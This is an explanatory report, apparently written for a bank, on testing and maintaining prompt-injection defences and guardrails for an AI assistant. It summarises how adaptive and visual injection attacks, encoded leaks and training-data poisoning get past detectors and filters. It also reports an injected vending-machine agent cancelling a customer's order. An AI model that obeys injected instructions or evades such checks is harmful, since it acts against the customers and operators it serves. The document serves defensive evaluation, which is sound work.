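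After 25 rounds, none of the defences had failed completely. Over longer runs, every defence that relied on screening customers' messages or giving the model better instructions reached the researchers' critical level. Input screening lasted 39 rounds, written security rules 49 and the sandwich defence 277, or about 2,770 messages. A 25-round test would have found little difference between the sandwich defence and one that never failed.

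Only the two configurations with an output filter had no leaks. The filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, and an attacker's prompts can't change how it compares strings. It checks for a short, known list of secrets, so developers don't have to list every way of asking for them, which would be impossible.

The result is limited, though, because the scoring software looked for the codes, the assistant's name and long phrases from the system prompt, which are almost exactly what the filter blocks. An encoded or paraphrased leak would have passed the filter and not been counted, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. They report 15,000 attacks without a leak, although six runs of 5,000 make 30,000. The 15,000 may be the total for each configuration.

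A further run used every defence except the output filter and produced 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks, none scoring above 0.10. Since a single code adds 0.30 to the score, none of the codes appeared word for word in any reply. So the combined defences protected the secrets in that run, and the claim that only output filtering held depends on counting fragments of the instructions as leaks. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells testing tools, and the paper recommends the company's products.

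A filter like this suits information that the bank can list or look up. Application code could check that every account number in a reply belongs to the customer who is logged in, but it couldn't recognise a share tip. For access codes, the bank can follow the paper's other, simpler advice and keep them out of the prompt.

### Attacks in pictures

The detectors discussed so far read text, but many agents now also look at images. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks on websites. One kind worked only from screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The attacks were pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices but led to a page or download the attacker controlled. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to revise each pop-up.

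The revised attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both kinds of agent. But most defences had hardly changed the success rates of the fixed pop-ups either, which were 92.0% against the screenshot agent and 89.3% against the other with no defence. Adaptation made a large difference only where a defence had worked at first. SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, had cut the fixed pop-ups' success rates to 24.3% and 15.9% respectively, but the revised ones succeeded 78.3% and 80.6% of the time.

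A text detector has no input when an agent works only from screenshots, so the study's one text-based detector could run only with the second kind of agent. It raised no alarms there because the attacker's wording appeared only in the image. The bank would have the same problem if customers could upload photographs of receipts or merchants could send scanned invoices. Software that extracts words from images would help with visible instructions, but these pop-ups contained no openly harmful text.

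All the agents in the study used fairly small models, so stronger ones might resist better. Pop-ups refined against one model also worked on two others 84% to 95% of the time on average, which means an attacker can prepare without access to the target. Retraining one detector on the fixed pop-ups stopped them completely, but the detector then flagged 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups.

### Whether an unlimited attacker matters to a business

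Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They point out that security researchers normally assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample resources. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of machines isn't secure in the way that good encryption is.

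A bank manager could fairly object that businesses don't manage risk by planning for an attacker with unlimited resources. Shops use locks that a skilled burglar can open. The surveys of practitioners suggest that attackers look for easy options, and a fraudster won't spend $10,000 on computing to extract information as trivial as the bank's opening hours. On this view, a 95% success rate for an unlimited attacker is a poor guide to next year's losses.

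The human contest weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. People succeeded in every scenario with limited information and no computing cluster. However, if each of 500 contestants spent two hours, the contest took 1,000 hours of skilled work, more than most fraudsters could put in.

A better reply is that finding a successful attack now takes fewer attempts. AutoDojo's attacker needed six revisions, and the visual attacks needed no more than ten rounds. The attacker also doesn't have to make all these attempts on the bank's live system, where someone might notice. In one of OpenAI's experiments, an automated attacker practised on a simulation of a vending-machine business run by an AI agent, then used what it had found to make the real agent cut prices and cancel a customer's order. An open-source detector makes such practice easier, since a fraudster can download it and test wordings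 at home, where the bank's limit on messages per customer doesn't apply.

An attacker can also spread the cost of an attack over many victims. Suppose that finding a working injection costs $300, and that it succeeds on half the customers who receive it and brings in $50 each time. The expected return from targeting one customer is $25, which is less than the attack cost, but the return from targeting 100 customers is $2,500.

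The bank can therefore use both kinds of result. A test with an unlimited attacker shows whether a defence is safe to rely on alone, and most defences tested so far are not. The bank also needs to know how much effort it takes to break a defence, so that it can judge whether a particular attacker would find it worthwhile.

### Adaptive tests with a budget

The attack budget should come from the bank's threat model. A logged-in customer with a script might send 1,000 messages and read every reply. A merchant might send 20 emails and see no replies, but could first practise on a downloaded copy of the detector. The test should run against the whole assistant with its defences switched on, and the testers should know what those defences are, as Nasr and colleagues recommend for human testers.

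Reporting success at several attack budgets is more informative than reporting a single rate. If testers reach 2 of 20 forbidden goals within ten messages, 5 within 100 and 12 within 1,000, the bank can estimate the effect of limiting each customer to 100 messages. Deep and colleagues warn against relying on tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds, though the right length depends on the attacker and the defence.

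Testers should also repeat each winning attack several times. A search keeps the best of many attempts, and some of those will have succeeded by luck. If each of 200 candidates has a true success rate of 2%, about four will succeed on their first try, and a report based on those tries would describe them as working attacks. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by running each selected page three more times.

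The fixed list is still useful for comparing one release with the next. Since its attacks don't change, a sudden rise in the number that succeed probably means something in the assistant got worse.

### Contests and automated attackers

Outside contests bring in people who don't share the developers' assumptions. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes Gray Swan's Arena, a site where people compete for prizes by breaking AI systems in simulated environments. (Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses.) In October 2026, Gray Swan launched a contest on indirect prompt injection with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

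Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first contest, in 2024, contestants broke some open models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but usually no more than about a day. Models have since become more robust. Attacking an agent also takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson said fewer people are now able and willing to do it. If so, few successful attacks in a contest could mean either that the systems have improved or that fewer skilled people took part.

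A public contest tests the model developers' systems, not the bank's assistant with its own tools and rules. The bank could hire testers to attack its test copy of the assistant, which would cost more but show how well its own setup resists attack. Gray Swan runs private contests for AI developers, with vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements, and a bank would need similar terms.

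Developers are also automating the work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models while they learned to resist it, a method known as self-play. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the other models for resisting them and finishing their original task. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios from an earlier contest, compared with 13% for the human contestants. GPT-Red could query the target repeatedly before submitting an attack. Another model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as the humans when it could not do this, so much of GPT-Red's advantage probably comes from these queries. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

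The results for GPT-5.6 show how much a robustness figure depends on the test.

| Test | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Fixed attacks from the human contest | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red attacking afresh in the contest's scenarios | Below 4% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and domains kept out of training | From 11% to just under 50% |

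The same model scores perfectly on the fixed list but often fails on the hardest material kept out of training, although Wallace and colleagues note that labelling errors can make a perfect score impossible. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that a success rate of about 3.8% on the stronger injections adds up over hundreds or thousands of attempts. But the tests left out the safeguards around the model in a product, which would stop some of these attacks.

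All these figures come from OpenAI, which keeps GPT-Red internal, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. The bank benefits only indirectly, by using a model trained against GPT-Red. That model's protection may be uneven, because GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. The bank could sensibly spend its own testing budget on these areas.

### Limiting the damage when detection fails

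Some defences restrict what the agent can do instead of trying to recognise attacks, so that a successful injection achieves less. Progent, for example, limits the agent's tool calls through a policy layer outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent cut the average attack success rate across three simulated applications from 25.8% to 4.2%.

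An adaptive attack on Progent in the same study succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The study calls the contrast with other defences "suggestive, not conclusive", and even that may overstate the evidence. An adaptive attacker can always go back to the standard attack, which succeeded 4.2% of the time, so the lower rate shows that this adaptive attack was weak. AutoDojo's attacker did somewhat better, succeeding 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini.

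Ma and colleagues found that Progent and two similar designs, DRIFT and ROPE, kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of user request, including the open-ended ones on which detectors did worst. Progent and ROPE reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by at most 7 percentage points, while DRIFT reduced it by 18 to 25 points on two of the models. CaMeL, a design that tracks where each piece of data came from, gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Two of the detectors, PIGuard and ProtectAI, also reduced completed tasks by a quarter to a half. Members of Ma's team had designed ROPE and DRIFT, so a test by outsiders would be useful.

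The bank could apply the same idea without adopting any of these systems. While the assistant summarises emails, the application can switch off its access to payments. At other times, the application can allow transfers only to payees the customer has already approved, cap the daily total, and ask the customer to confirm each payment on a screen the assistant can't alter. An injection that got past the detector would then have no direct way to send money to a stranger.

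These limits wouldn't stop the merchant who wants the assistant to praise a shop, because the assistant can write a misleading summary without calling a tool. The bank could show the original email beside the summary so that a customer who doubts the summary can check it.

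## Updating a deployed guardrail as new threats appear

A guardrail learns to detect attacks from its training data, so attacks invented later can get past it. The bank's detector could pass every test at release and still catch fewer attacks a year later, even if nobody has changed it.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this decline in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade this detector, so its miss rate might have risen faster against attackers who adapted to it.

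### The manual cycle and its backlog

Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, sells a guardrail that screens users' messages and language models' replies. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's staff used to update it. The security team discovered a new kind of attack, analysts triaged it, annotators labelled new examples, and engineers retrained the guardrail and redeployed it. Each threat took from a few days to a couple of weeks to handle, and the staff could deal with three or four a month.

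Fifteen new threats needed an update between April and June 2026, a period Ming and colleagues count as two months. At about 7.5 new threats a month, the backlog would have grown by about four a month under the old pace of updates. After six months, 24 threats would still need an update, and clearing them would take nearly seven months even if no more arrived. If the 15 threats were spread over three full months, the backlog would grow by only one or two a month.

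### How Sangfor's system prepares an update

Sangfor now uses a system called SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails) for most of this work. Two kinds of failure can start an update. The guardrail may miss a familiar harmful request that someone has rewritten in a new form, such as classical Chinese or mathematical notation, or it may miss a request whose content is new to it. For example, a request for help with a betting strategy looks ordinary, and a guardrail that has never been trained on gambling may let it through.

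The security team learns about new forms of attack from customers' reports, its own exercises, research papers and security forums. It learns about new content to block mainly from customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting through the guardrail.

SESG also searches for new content by measuring how much each text differs from the training data. The software encodes each text x as a list of numbers, φ(x), finds the ten most similar training examples and calculates a novelty score:

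s(x) = average of [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))] over the ten nearest training examples x′

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. A text's score is 1 minus the average of its ten cosines, so an average of 0.62 gives a score of 0.38. To set the threshold, the software scores each training example against the others and takes the 99th percentile of those scores. If the threshold is 0.25, a text with a score of 0.38 counts as novel.

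Even if the bank's messages matched the training data, about 1% would exceed this threshold, or 10,000 a day if the bank handles a million texts daily. SESG therefore groups similar novel texts and shows a group to staff only when it has at least 30 members. Staff decide whether the group is a new harm, a harmless change in what people write about, or noise. An attack that only a few people use might never form a large enough group. Ming and colleagues don't report how many of the 15 threats were found using the score, so its contribution is unclear.

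After confirming a threat, staff supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training texts, half harmful and half harmless. If the threat takes a new form, the models rewrite both harmful and harmless requests in that style and keep their original labels, so the guardrail learns not to block a message for its style alone. If the threat involves new content, the harmless texts cover the same subject as the harmful ones. For example, to block share tips, the bank could pair a request for a fund to buy with a question about what a fund is.

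SESG then checks the format and label of each text, using rules specific to the threat. It also checks the batch as a whole, for example to confirm that a new style appears in all ten of Sangfor's categories of harm. Texts that fail go back for repair.

Next, the deployed guardrail classifies each text eight times. SESG counts a text as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or its average confidence is 80% or less. SESG keeps all the hard texts. It also adds up to half as many easy texts as hard ones for the label the guardrail handles better, and up to a quarter as many for the other label.

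Suppose the guardrail misses many of the new attacks, so that 1,400 of the 2,000 harmful texts are hard but only 600 of the 2,000 harmless texts are. SESG would keep 1,400 + 350 = 1,750 harmful texts and 600 + 300 = 900 harmless ones. Most of the training would focus on the missed attacks, while the extra harmless texts would help keep the guardrail from blocking too much.

In the gambling update, this selection gave an F1 of 98.61 with 2,740 texts, compared with 97.32 with all 4,000. The difference is nine of the 756 test cases, so the main benefit is probably that training takes less compute. Keeping only the hard texts reduced F1 to 90.06.

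### The rule for deploying an update

Each update trains a new model from the same starting point, using the texts kept from every update so far. SESG then measures the model's F1 on the new threat and on earlier ones, and chooses between three actions:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, it generates new training texts.
- If F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and no earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points, it deploys the model.
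- In all other cases, it repairs the model with further training that concentrates on the texts the model still gets wrong.

If a second attempt fails, staff take over.

Suppose a new model scores 96.2 on the new threat, but its F1 on gambling has fallen from 98 to 92. The score on the new threat is high enough, but the 6-point drop on gambling is too large, so SESG repairs the model. If the repaired model scores 95.8 on the new threat and 94.5 on gambling, the drop from the original 98 is only 3.5 points, so SESG deploys it. A model that scored 88 on the new threat would need new training texts, however well it did on gambling.

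SESG compares each model only with the previous version, so small losses could add up. If the score on an earlier threat dropped 4 points in each of five updates, it would fall from 98 to 78 without breaking the rule. The bank could prevent this by also comparing each score with the best earlier one. The rule doesn't cover general benchmarks either, so a model could get worse at ordinary screening and still go live.

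Neither problem shows up in the published results. After six updates, SESG's score on each threat was at most 0.6 points lower than when it first dealt with that threat. F1 on six general benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points overall, although one benchmark fell by 4 points in the gambling update before recovering.

### What the updates achieved

An update takes about 16 hours from the moment staff start confirming a threat. This consists of about two hours of staff work, five hours of generating texts, three hours of checking them, and six hours of training on eight specialised chips. Repairing the model adds about eight hours, for a total of 24. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. These times exclude the final release review and the time before a threat is noticed.

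SESG dealt with 14 of the 15 threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, and staff took over. Ming and colleagues published results for six of the 15 threats. The table gives SESG's F1 for each, alongside the highest F1 among eight guardrails that received no updates.

| New threat | Before any update | After its own update | After all six updates | Best of eight other guardrails |
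|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 | 93.39 |
| False territorial claims | 21.56 | 98.98 | 99.12 | 27.05 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 99.21 | 99.22 | 88.79 |
| Gambling | 52.42 | 98.61 | 98.20 | 84.24 |
| Role-play | 84.13 | 98.44 | 97.87 | 86.59 |
| Mathematical notation | 57.95 | 97.00 | 97.00 | 78.35 |

The improvements are large, but the test sets probably exaggerate them. Sangfor built these sets mostly from live messages, choosing attacks its guardrail had missed and harmless messages it had wrongly flagged, so the original guardrail was bound to do badly. The comparison with other guardrails also depends on policy, because Sangfor's categories follow local content rules. A developer elsewhere may never have meant to block, for example, a false claim about which country a city belongs to.

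Ming and colleagues also tested the final version on three sets of published attacks, and it scored between 92 and 97. This is better evidence that the guardrail learned to recognize attacks beyond Sangfor's own examples. But the three sets contain no harmless texts, so a guardrail that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

The updates helped less against threats that SESG hadn't dealt with yet. Five earlier updates raised F1 on mathematical notation from 57.95 to only 68.67. Repairing the role-play model improved its score on every threat it had trained on but reduced its F1 on mathematical notation from 73.19 to 68.67. This is only one case, but it suggests that a closer fit to known threats can weaken protection against new ones.

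SESG handles only a single request or a request with one reply, so it wouldn't learn from an attack that a customer spread over a long conversation with the bank's assistant. Most of the evidence about the product's performance in use comes from Ming and colleagues, several of whom work at Sangfor, which sells it. Sangfor has released the test sets, so outsiders can at least examine the cases behind the scores.

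### Updates with less human work

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that detects new attacks itself. The researchers worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator with a customer-service assistant. The guardrail measures how far each prompt is from typical safe and unsafe training prompts, and treats the most unusual ones as possible new attacks. Each of these prompts triggers a small update to a few added parameters, and the rest of the model stays unchanged.

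In a simulation with ten known types of jailbreak, this trigger caught about 95% of the attacks. AdaptiveGuard then needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate for each type. But Yang and colleagues ran the updates and tests only on attacks that the trigger had already caught. Their precision figure also implies that the trigger reacted to about 33 of 954 plainly worded prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, the bank would get about 35,000 false alarms a day.

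The small updates kept AdaptiveGuard's F1 on plainly worded prompts at about 0.85, while full retraining lowered it to 0.80. About two-thirds of those test prompts were unsafe, so a guardrail that flagged every prompt would also score 0.80. The updates used only attack prompts, so full retraining may have made the guardrail flag nearly everything. Sangfor's harmless training texts should reduce this risk.

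When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's threats, it scored 18.80 on false territorial claims and 70.05 on dangerous safety advice. The texts for these two threats looked ordinary, so they never set off the trigger. The other four threats set it off, but AdaptiveGuard marked only 20–60% of the new texts as unusual. Although SESG's designers ran this comparison, the result is believable because a trigger that relies on detecting unusual text will tend to miss harmful requests in ordinary language.

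Each week, Piet and colleagues' detector labelled the new prompts and then trained on its own labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, the same as a detector retrained on human labels. Without retraining, it caught 95.8%.

This worked because most jailbreaks in the data changed slowly, and a month of human labels gave the detector a good start. With only one week of human labels and monthly retraining, it did no better than a detector that was never updated. It also caught only 10–14% of the harmful attacks from two unfamiliar, software-generated families. A detector that labels a new attack as harmless then trains on that mistake.

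Piet and colleagues therefore added a separate monitor. When a prompt produces a harmful reply, the monitor checks whether the same wording also gets the model to answer other forbidden requests. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the two families. Because it raises more false alarms, they suggest using it to alert staff rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

### Forgetting, poisoning and over-blocking

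Training a model on new examples can make it worse at tasks it has already learned. Sangfor reduces this risk by retraining on all the examples it has kept, which takes more computing as they accumulate. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes training a separate model for each new threat and leaving the existing ones unchanged. A router selects which model should check each text. This protects what the older models have learned, but the router could send an attack to the wrong model.

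Attackers can try to poison a guardrail that learns from live traffic, because they may have written some of the text it learns from. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that tampering with about 1% of the training data could make a classifier flag nearly all harmless requests of a chosen kind or miss most attacks.

Sangfor has a person confirm each threat, partly to make poisoning harder. The bank could also limit how many training examples come from one customer or merchant. Before deploying an update, it should test the new version on harmless messages that never came through the update system, and check the results for each subject separately, in case the guardrail has started blocking every question about one subject, such as mortgages.

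Each update can also add a few false alarms. If 15 updates each raised the FPR by 0.02 percentage points, the bank would get about 3,000 more false alarms a day on a million texts. But an update can also reduce over-blocking. Sangfor's guardrail flagged 67% of the harmless role-play requests in the test set before its updates and 1.7% afterwards. Neither figure shows how often the guardrail blocks an ordinary customer, because the test set contains few ordinary requests.

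A trial on live traffic gives a better answer. Anthropic ran an updated set of classifiers in shadow mode from December 2025 to January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that they would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the share of queries wrongly refused was at most 0.05%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The bank could run each new version alongside the old one and have staff read the messages on which they disagree.

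### Threats that nobody notices

A fast update helps only after someone has noticed the attack. Suppose a new attack on the bank goes unnoticed for 30 days, with 20 attempts a day, and the update takes another 14 days. The old guardrail would face 880 attempts. If the update took one day, it would face 620. If the update still took 14 days but the bank noticed the attack after 15, it would face 580, so in this example noticing sooner helps slightly more than updating faster.

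Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, include several ways to find failures. Real-time classifiers block a narrow range of information about dangerous weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), more powerful classifiers check for missed attacks afterwards, when speed matters less. Other companies search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and Anthropic pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 to report jailbreaks that work across many questions.

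These payments also let Anthropic test whether its monitors detect such weaknesses, which is one of the aims listed in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. If the bank hired testers who made 50 successful attacks and its monitoring found 20, it could roughly estimate what share of similar attacks it was missing.

US and UK government testers have also found weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the testers built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak until it worked widely. Anthropic is using the result to improve its safeguards.

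Anthropic ranks the jailbreaks it learns about by severity. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one response, in which a language model writes many similar attacks and engineers train a classifier on them. This response comes from *Rapid Response* (2024), which found that the method substantially reduced successful attacks but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests.

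Anthropic estimates that adjusting a classifier often takes 1 to 10 days, while fixing a more basic weakness revealed by an attack may take weeks or months. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours is much shorter, but the two companies protect against different threats and may not count the same steps.

### Rules and stored examples as stopgaps

While preparing a new version, engineers can add a rule that blocks a particular phrase or sender. They can also store examples of the attack for the guardrail to compare with new messages. If the guardrail reads its rules from a list, as Uber's does, they can edit the list.

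Ming and colleagues argue that these methods are too narrow. An attack in a new form won't match the existing rules, and stored examples often fail to catch variants. But SESG also needs examples before it can respond to a threat. Its main advantage is that retraining on thousands of variations may help the guardrail recognise unseen versions.

If a merchant's email made the bank's assistant recommend a shop, engineers could block the exact wording within an hour and start retraining the same day. Before switching on the rule, they should run it on last week's emails to see how many harmless ones it would block. They should also give the rule an expiry date.

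At the earlier costs of $4 for each harmless text blocked and $500 for each attack missed, a rule that blocks 300 harmless emails a day costs $1,200 a day. If it also stops 20 attacks a day, it prevents $10,000 in losses and is worth keeping. Once the retrained guardrail catches 19 of those 20 attacks by itself, the rule prevents only $500 in losses a day, less than it costs, and the bank should remove it.

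## Maintenance, ownership and governance of the tools

The bank's staff can retrain their own guardrail, but they usually depend on outsiders for the scanner that tests it. Those outsiders decide when to release a new version, which attacks to include and how the scanner scores replies.

### Four release histories

A recent release of a robustness tool doesn't necessarily contain recent attacks. TextAttack looked abandoned in April 2025, when Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, recorded that the code had not changed since July 25, 2024, and that 72 problems or requests were still open. The developers have since released version 0.3.11, and the Python Package Index, a site for sharing Python software, verified the signature on its files on August 14, 2026. But the newest attack listed in *TextAttack* comes from a 2023 paper, and the developers still describe the project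 as "alpha", almost seven years after they started it.

Nvidia's garak changes more often. piwheels' *garak* lists 28 versions between June 2023 and March 2025, although eight of them came out in July 2023. Version 0.12.0 came out in July 2025 (garak, 2025) and version 0.14.0 in February 2026, according to AppSec Santa, a site about security tools. garak has since reached version 0.15.0.

Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* lists 21 versions, ending with 1.1.0. *PyRIT*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, gives that version's release date as September 4, 2026. Version 1.0.0, released six weeks earlier, introduced a new structure for attacks and scorers and added some attacks adapted from garak.

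Promptfoo has released new versions fastest. Version 0.119.14 came out on December 1, 2025 (Promptfoo, 2025), and version 0.120.12 on January 12, 2026 (Promptfoo, 2026). If the developers skipped no version numbers, they released 13 versions in those six weeks, or about one every three days.

Frequent releases create work for the bank, because someone has to check what each version changed. Large rewrites can also break the bank's own code. PyRIT's developers explain in *Releases* that they rewrote large parts of the software for version 0.10.0, and they promise to phase out old functions more gradually from then on.

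The number of open issues is a poor measure of quality because active projects with many users attract more reports. In May 2025 Ecosyste.ms counted 351 open issues for garak, nearly five times TextAttack's total, but garak's developers had changed the code only two days earlier. It is more useful to know whether a project has instructions for reporting security flaws. The records list a file with such instructions for garak but not for TextAttack, and Microsoft asks people to report flaws in PyRIT privately to its security team.

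### How a new version changes the score

If the bank scans its assistant in June, upgrades the scanner, and scans again in September, the attack success rate (ASR) may differ because the assistant changed or because the upgrade changed the scanner's prompts, evaluator or default settings.

Promptfoo's developers have changed their evaluators several times. One early version stopped counting empty replies as failures and corrected false alarms in several evaluators, including those for self-harm and talk about competitors. If an older version had counted 100 of 1,000 replies as successful attacks, and 60 of those were empty, the update would have lowered the attack success rate from 10% to 4% with no change in the assistant.

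Promptfoo's *Release Notes* (2026) list later changes that could also affect a score. In November 2025 the developers added the time to the grading instructions for all their attack tests. They also switched VLGuard, a test for models that read images, to a dataset under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse material freely. They probably made this switch for legal reasons rather than to improve the test.

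CalypsoAI, which sells a testing service, announced more than 11,500 new hostile prompts and an improved evaluator in the same update (*Release notes*, 2025). A customer whose overall attack success rate rose afterwards couldn't tell from that figure which change was responsible.

garak's developers are open about the problem. They warn in garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* that no garak score is stable over time, that they intend this, and that a newer version will most likely give the same system a worse score. They also explain how garak reduces a whole scan to one number between 1 and 5, where 5 is best:

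- Each pairing of an attack with a detector gets two grades from 1 to 5. One is for the share of replies that pass, and the other is for how the target compares with recent models. garak keeps the lower grade.
- garak calculates the harmonic mean of the grades in Tier 1, its most important group of attacks, and does the same for Tier 2. It leaves out the lower tiers.
- The final score is an average in which Tier 1 counts twice as much as Tier 2.

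A harmonic mean is the number of grades divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so one low grade pulls it down a lot. If the assistant has Tier 1 grades of 5, 4 and 2 and Tier 2 grades of 4 and 4, then:

Tier 1 = 3 / (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/2) ≈ 3.16

Tier 2 = 4

score = (2 × 3.16 + 4) / 3 ≈ 3.4

If the next version adds one Tier 1 attack and the assistant gets a grade of 1 on it, Tier 1 falls to 4 / 1.95 ≈ 2.05 and the score to 2.7. A manager who saw only the two scores would think the assistant had become less secure, when the score fell because of the added attack.

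The reference models that garak uses for comparison change too. If the assistant passes 80% of the time on some attack, and the reference models average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the assistant is one standard deviation above average. If garak's developers replace the reference models with newer ones that average 85% with the same standard deviation, the assistant's 80% is half a standard deviation below average.

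Garak's developers warn that relying on the single score instead of reading the full results is a security risk. The tool's documentation also states that its results are not scientifically valid, because scores from different attacks have no common scale.

Updates to an attack library can change its results. TextAttack's *Releases* lists a fix for a bug that undercounted the queries per attack, and a later change that made one attack match the paper that had proposed it. Default settings can matter even more. When TextAttack's developers tightened the constraints on two synonym attacks to preserve the texts' meaning and grammar, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

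Some changes are easy to miss because they affect only a tool's default settings. Safety CLI, a service that tracks software packages, lists two such changes from garak's first weeks. The developers switched two groups of attacks to smaller sets of prompts and removed the default random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. The same command would therefore have run different tests before and after these changes.

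### Freezing one test set and refreshing another

The bank can prevent most of these problems by pinning the scanner, which means using one exact version for every scan. garak's developers recommend comparing its overall scores only between runs with the same version and settings. garak also prints a checksum with each score, and scores with different checksums aren't comparable.

Pinning the scanner's version doesn't pin everything the scanner relies on. If it uses a hosted model to judge replies, the company that runs the model can change it at any time. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, which covers commercial services such as Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxicity. The companies retrain these services frequently, so a score from last year and one from today may come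 from different models. The bank should therefore pin the judge model's version too, or use a judge that runs on its own computers.

Mozilla AI's guardrail library automatically checks whether benchmark scores can be compared. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* explains that every score comes with a description of the conditions behind it, including the dataset revision. The library treats two scores as comparable only if these descriptions match.

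However, a pinned test becomes less informative over time. It contains no attacks developed after its release, and engineers gradually fix the weaknesses it finds. After a year, a falling attack success rate may show only that the bank has repaired the failures it already knew about. Old software may also stop working with new models, and it lacks the security fixes made in later versions.

The bank therefore needs two sets of tests. A frozen set stays the same between scans, so it shows the trend. A refreshed set uses the latest scanner and newly published attacks to find new weaknesses. The bank should keep the refreshed set's attack success rate off its trend chart, because the test is different each time.

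Eventually the frozen set will be too old to be useful. Before replacing it, the bank should run the old and new scanners on the same assistant. Suppose 1,000 attempts in each scan give these success rates:

| | June assistant | September assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 6% | 5% |
| New scanner | Not run | 11% |

The ASR measured with the old scanner fell from 6% to 5% in September, a drop that could easily be chance. The new scanner gave 11% that month, and the 6-point gap must come mostly from the scanners themselves. Without the old scanner's September result, the ASR would seem to have risen from 6% to 11%.

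To find out which part of the scanner caused the gap, the bank can apply the new evaluator to the replies stored from the old scan. If that raises the rate from 5% to 8%, the evaluator accounts for about half of the gap and the new prompts for the rest. Since July 2025, Promptfoo's enterprise customers have been able to regrade an old scan in a similar way without repeating it. garak's *going further* explains that a garak report stores the model's settings along with every prompt, reply and score, so an engineer could do the same with some extra work.

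The old and new scans may also differ in how many replies they collect for each prompt. garak's *Reporting* describes a measure called hit@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k replies to a prompt would be a successful attack. If a scan collected n replies to a prompt and c of them were successes, the standard estimate is:

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. garak averages the result over all prompts.

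Suppose the old scan collected five replies per prompt and the new one collects ten. If two of the ten replies to a prompt are successes, hit@5 for that prompt is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The bank can compare the average hit@5 in the new scan with the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in the old one. If it instead counted prompts with any success in both scans, the new scan would look worse because it made twice as many attempts.

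### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo. Techzine reports that OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its enterprise platform for creating and managing AI agents. Promptfoo began as an open-source project in 2024 and had raised $23.6 million. According to OpenAI, more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used it.

OpenAI's deal to acquire Promptfoo was still subject to the usual conditions when Techzine reported it. An anonymous wiki, ai-era.pages.dev's *Promptfoo*, quotes a later banner on Promptfoo's website stating that Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI.

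Promptfoo used the MIT licence well before the deal, according to a file in its code on GitHub, and the wiki reports that it still does. Techzine's article mentions no commitment from OpenAI to keep that licence. The licence lets the bank keep using and changing any version it already has, whatever OpenAI decides, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to release future versions on the same terms or to keep adding new attacks to the free edition.

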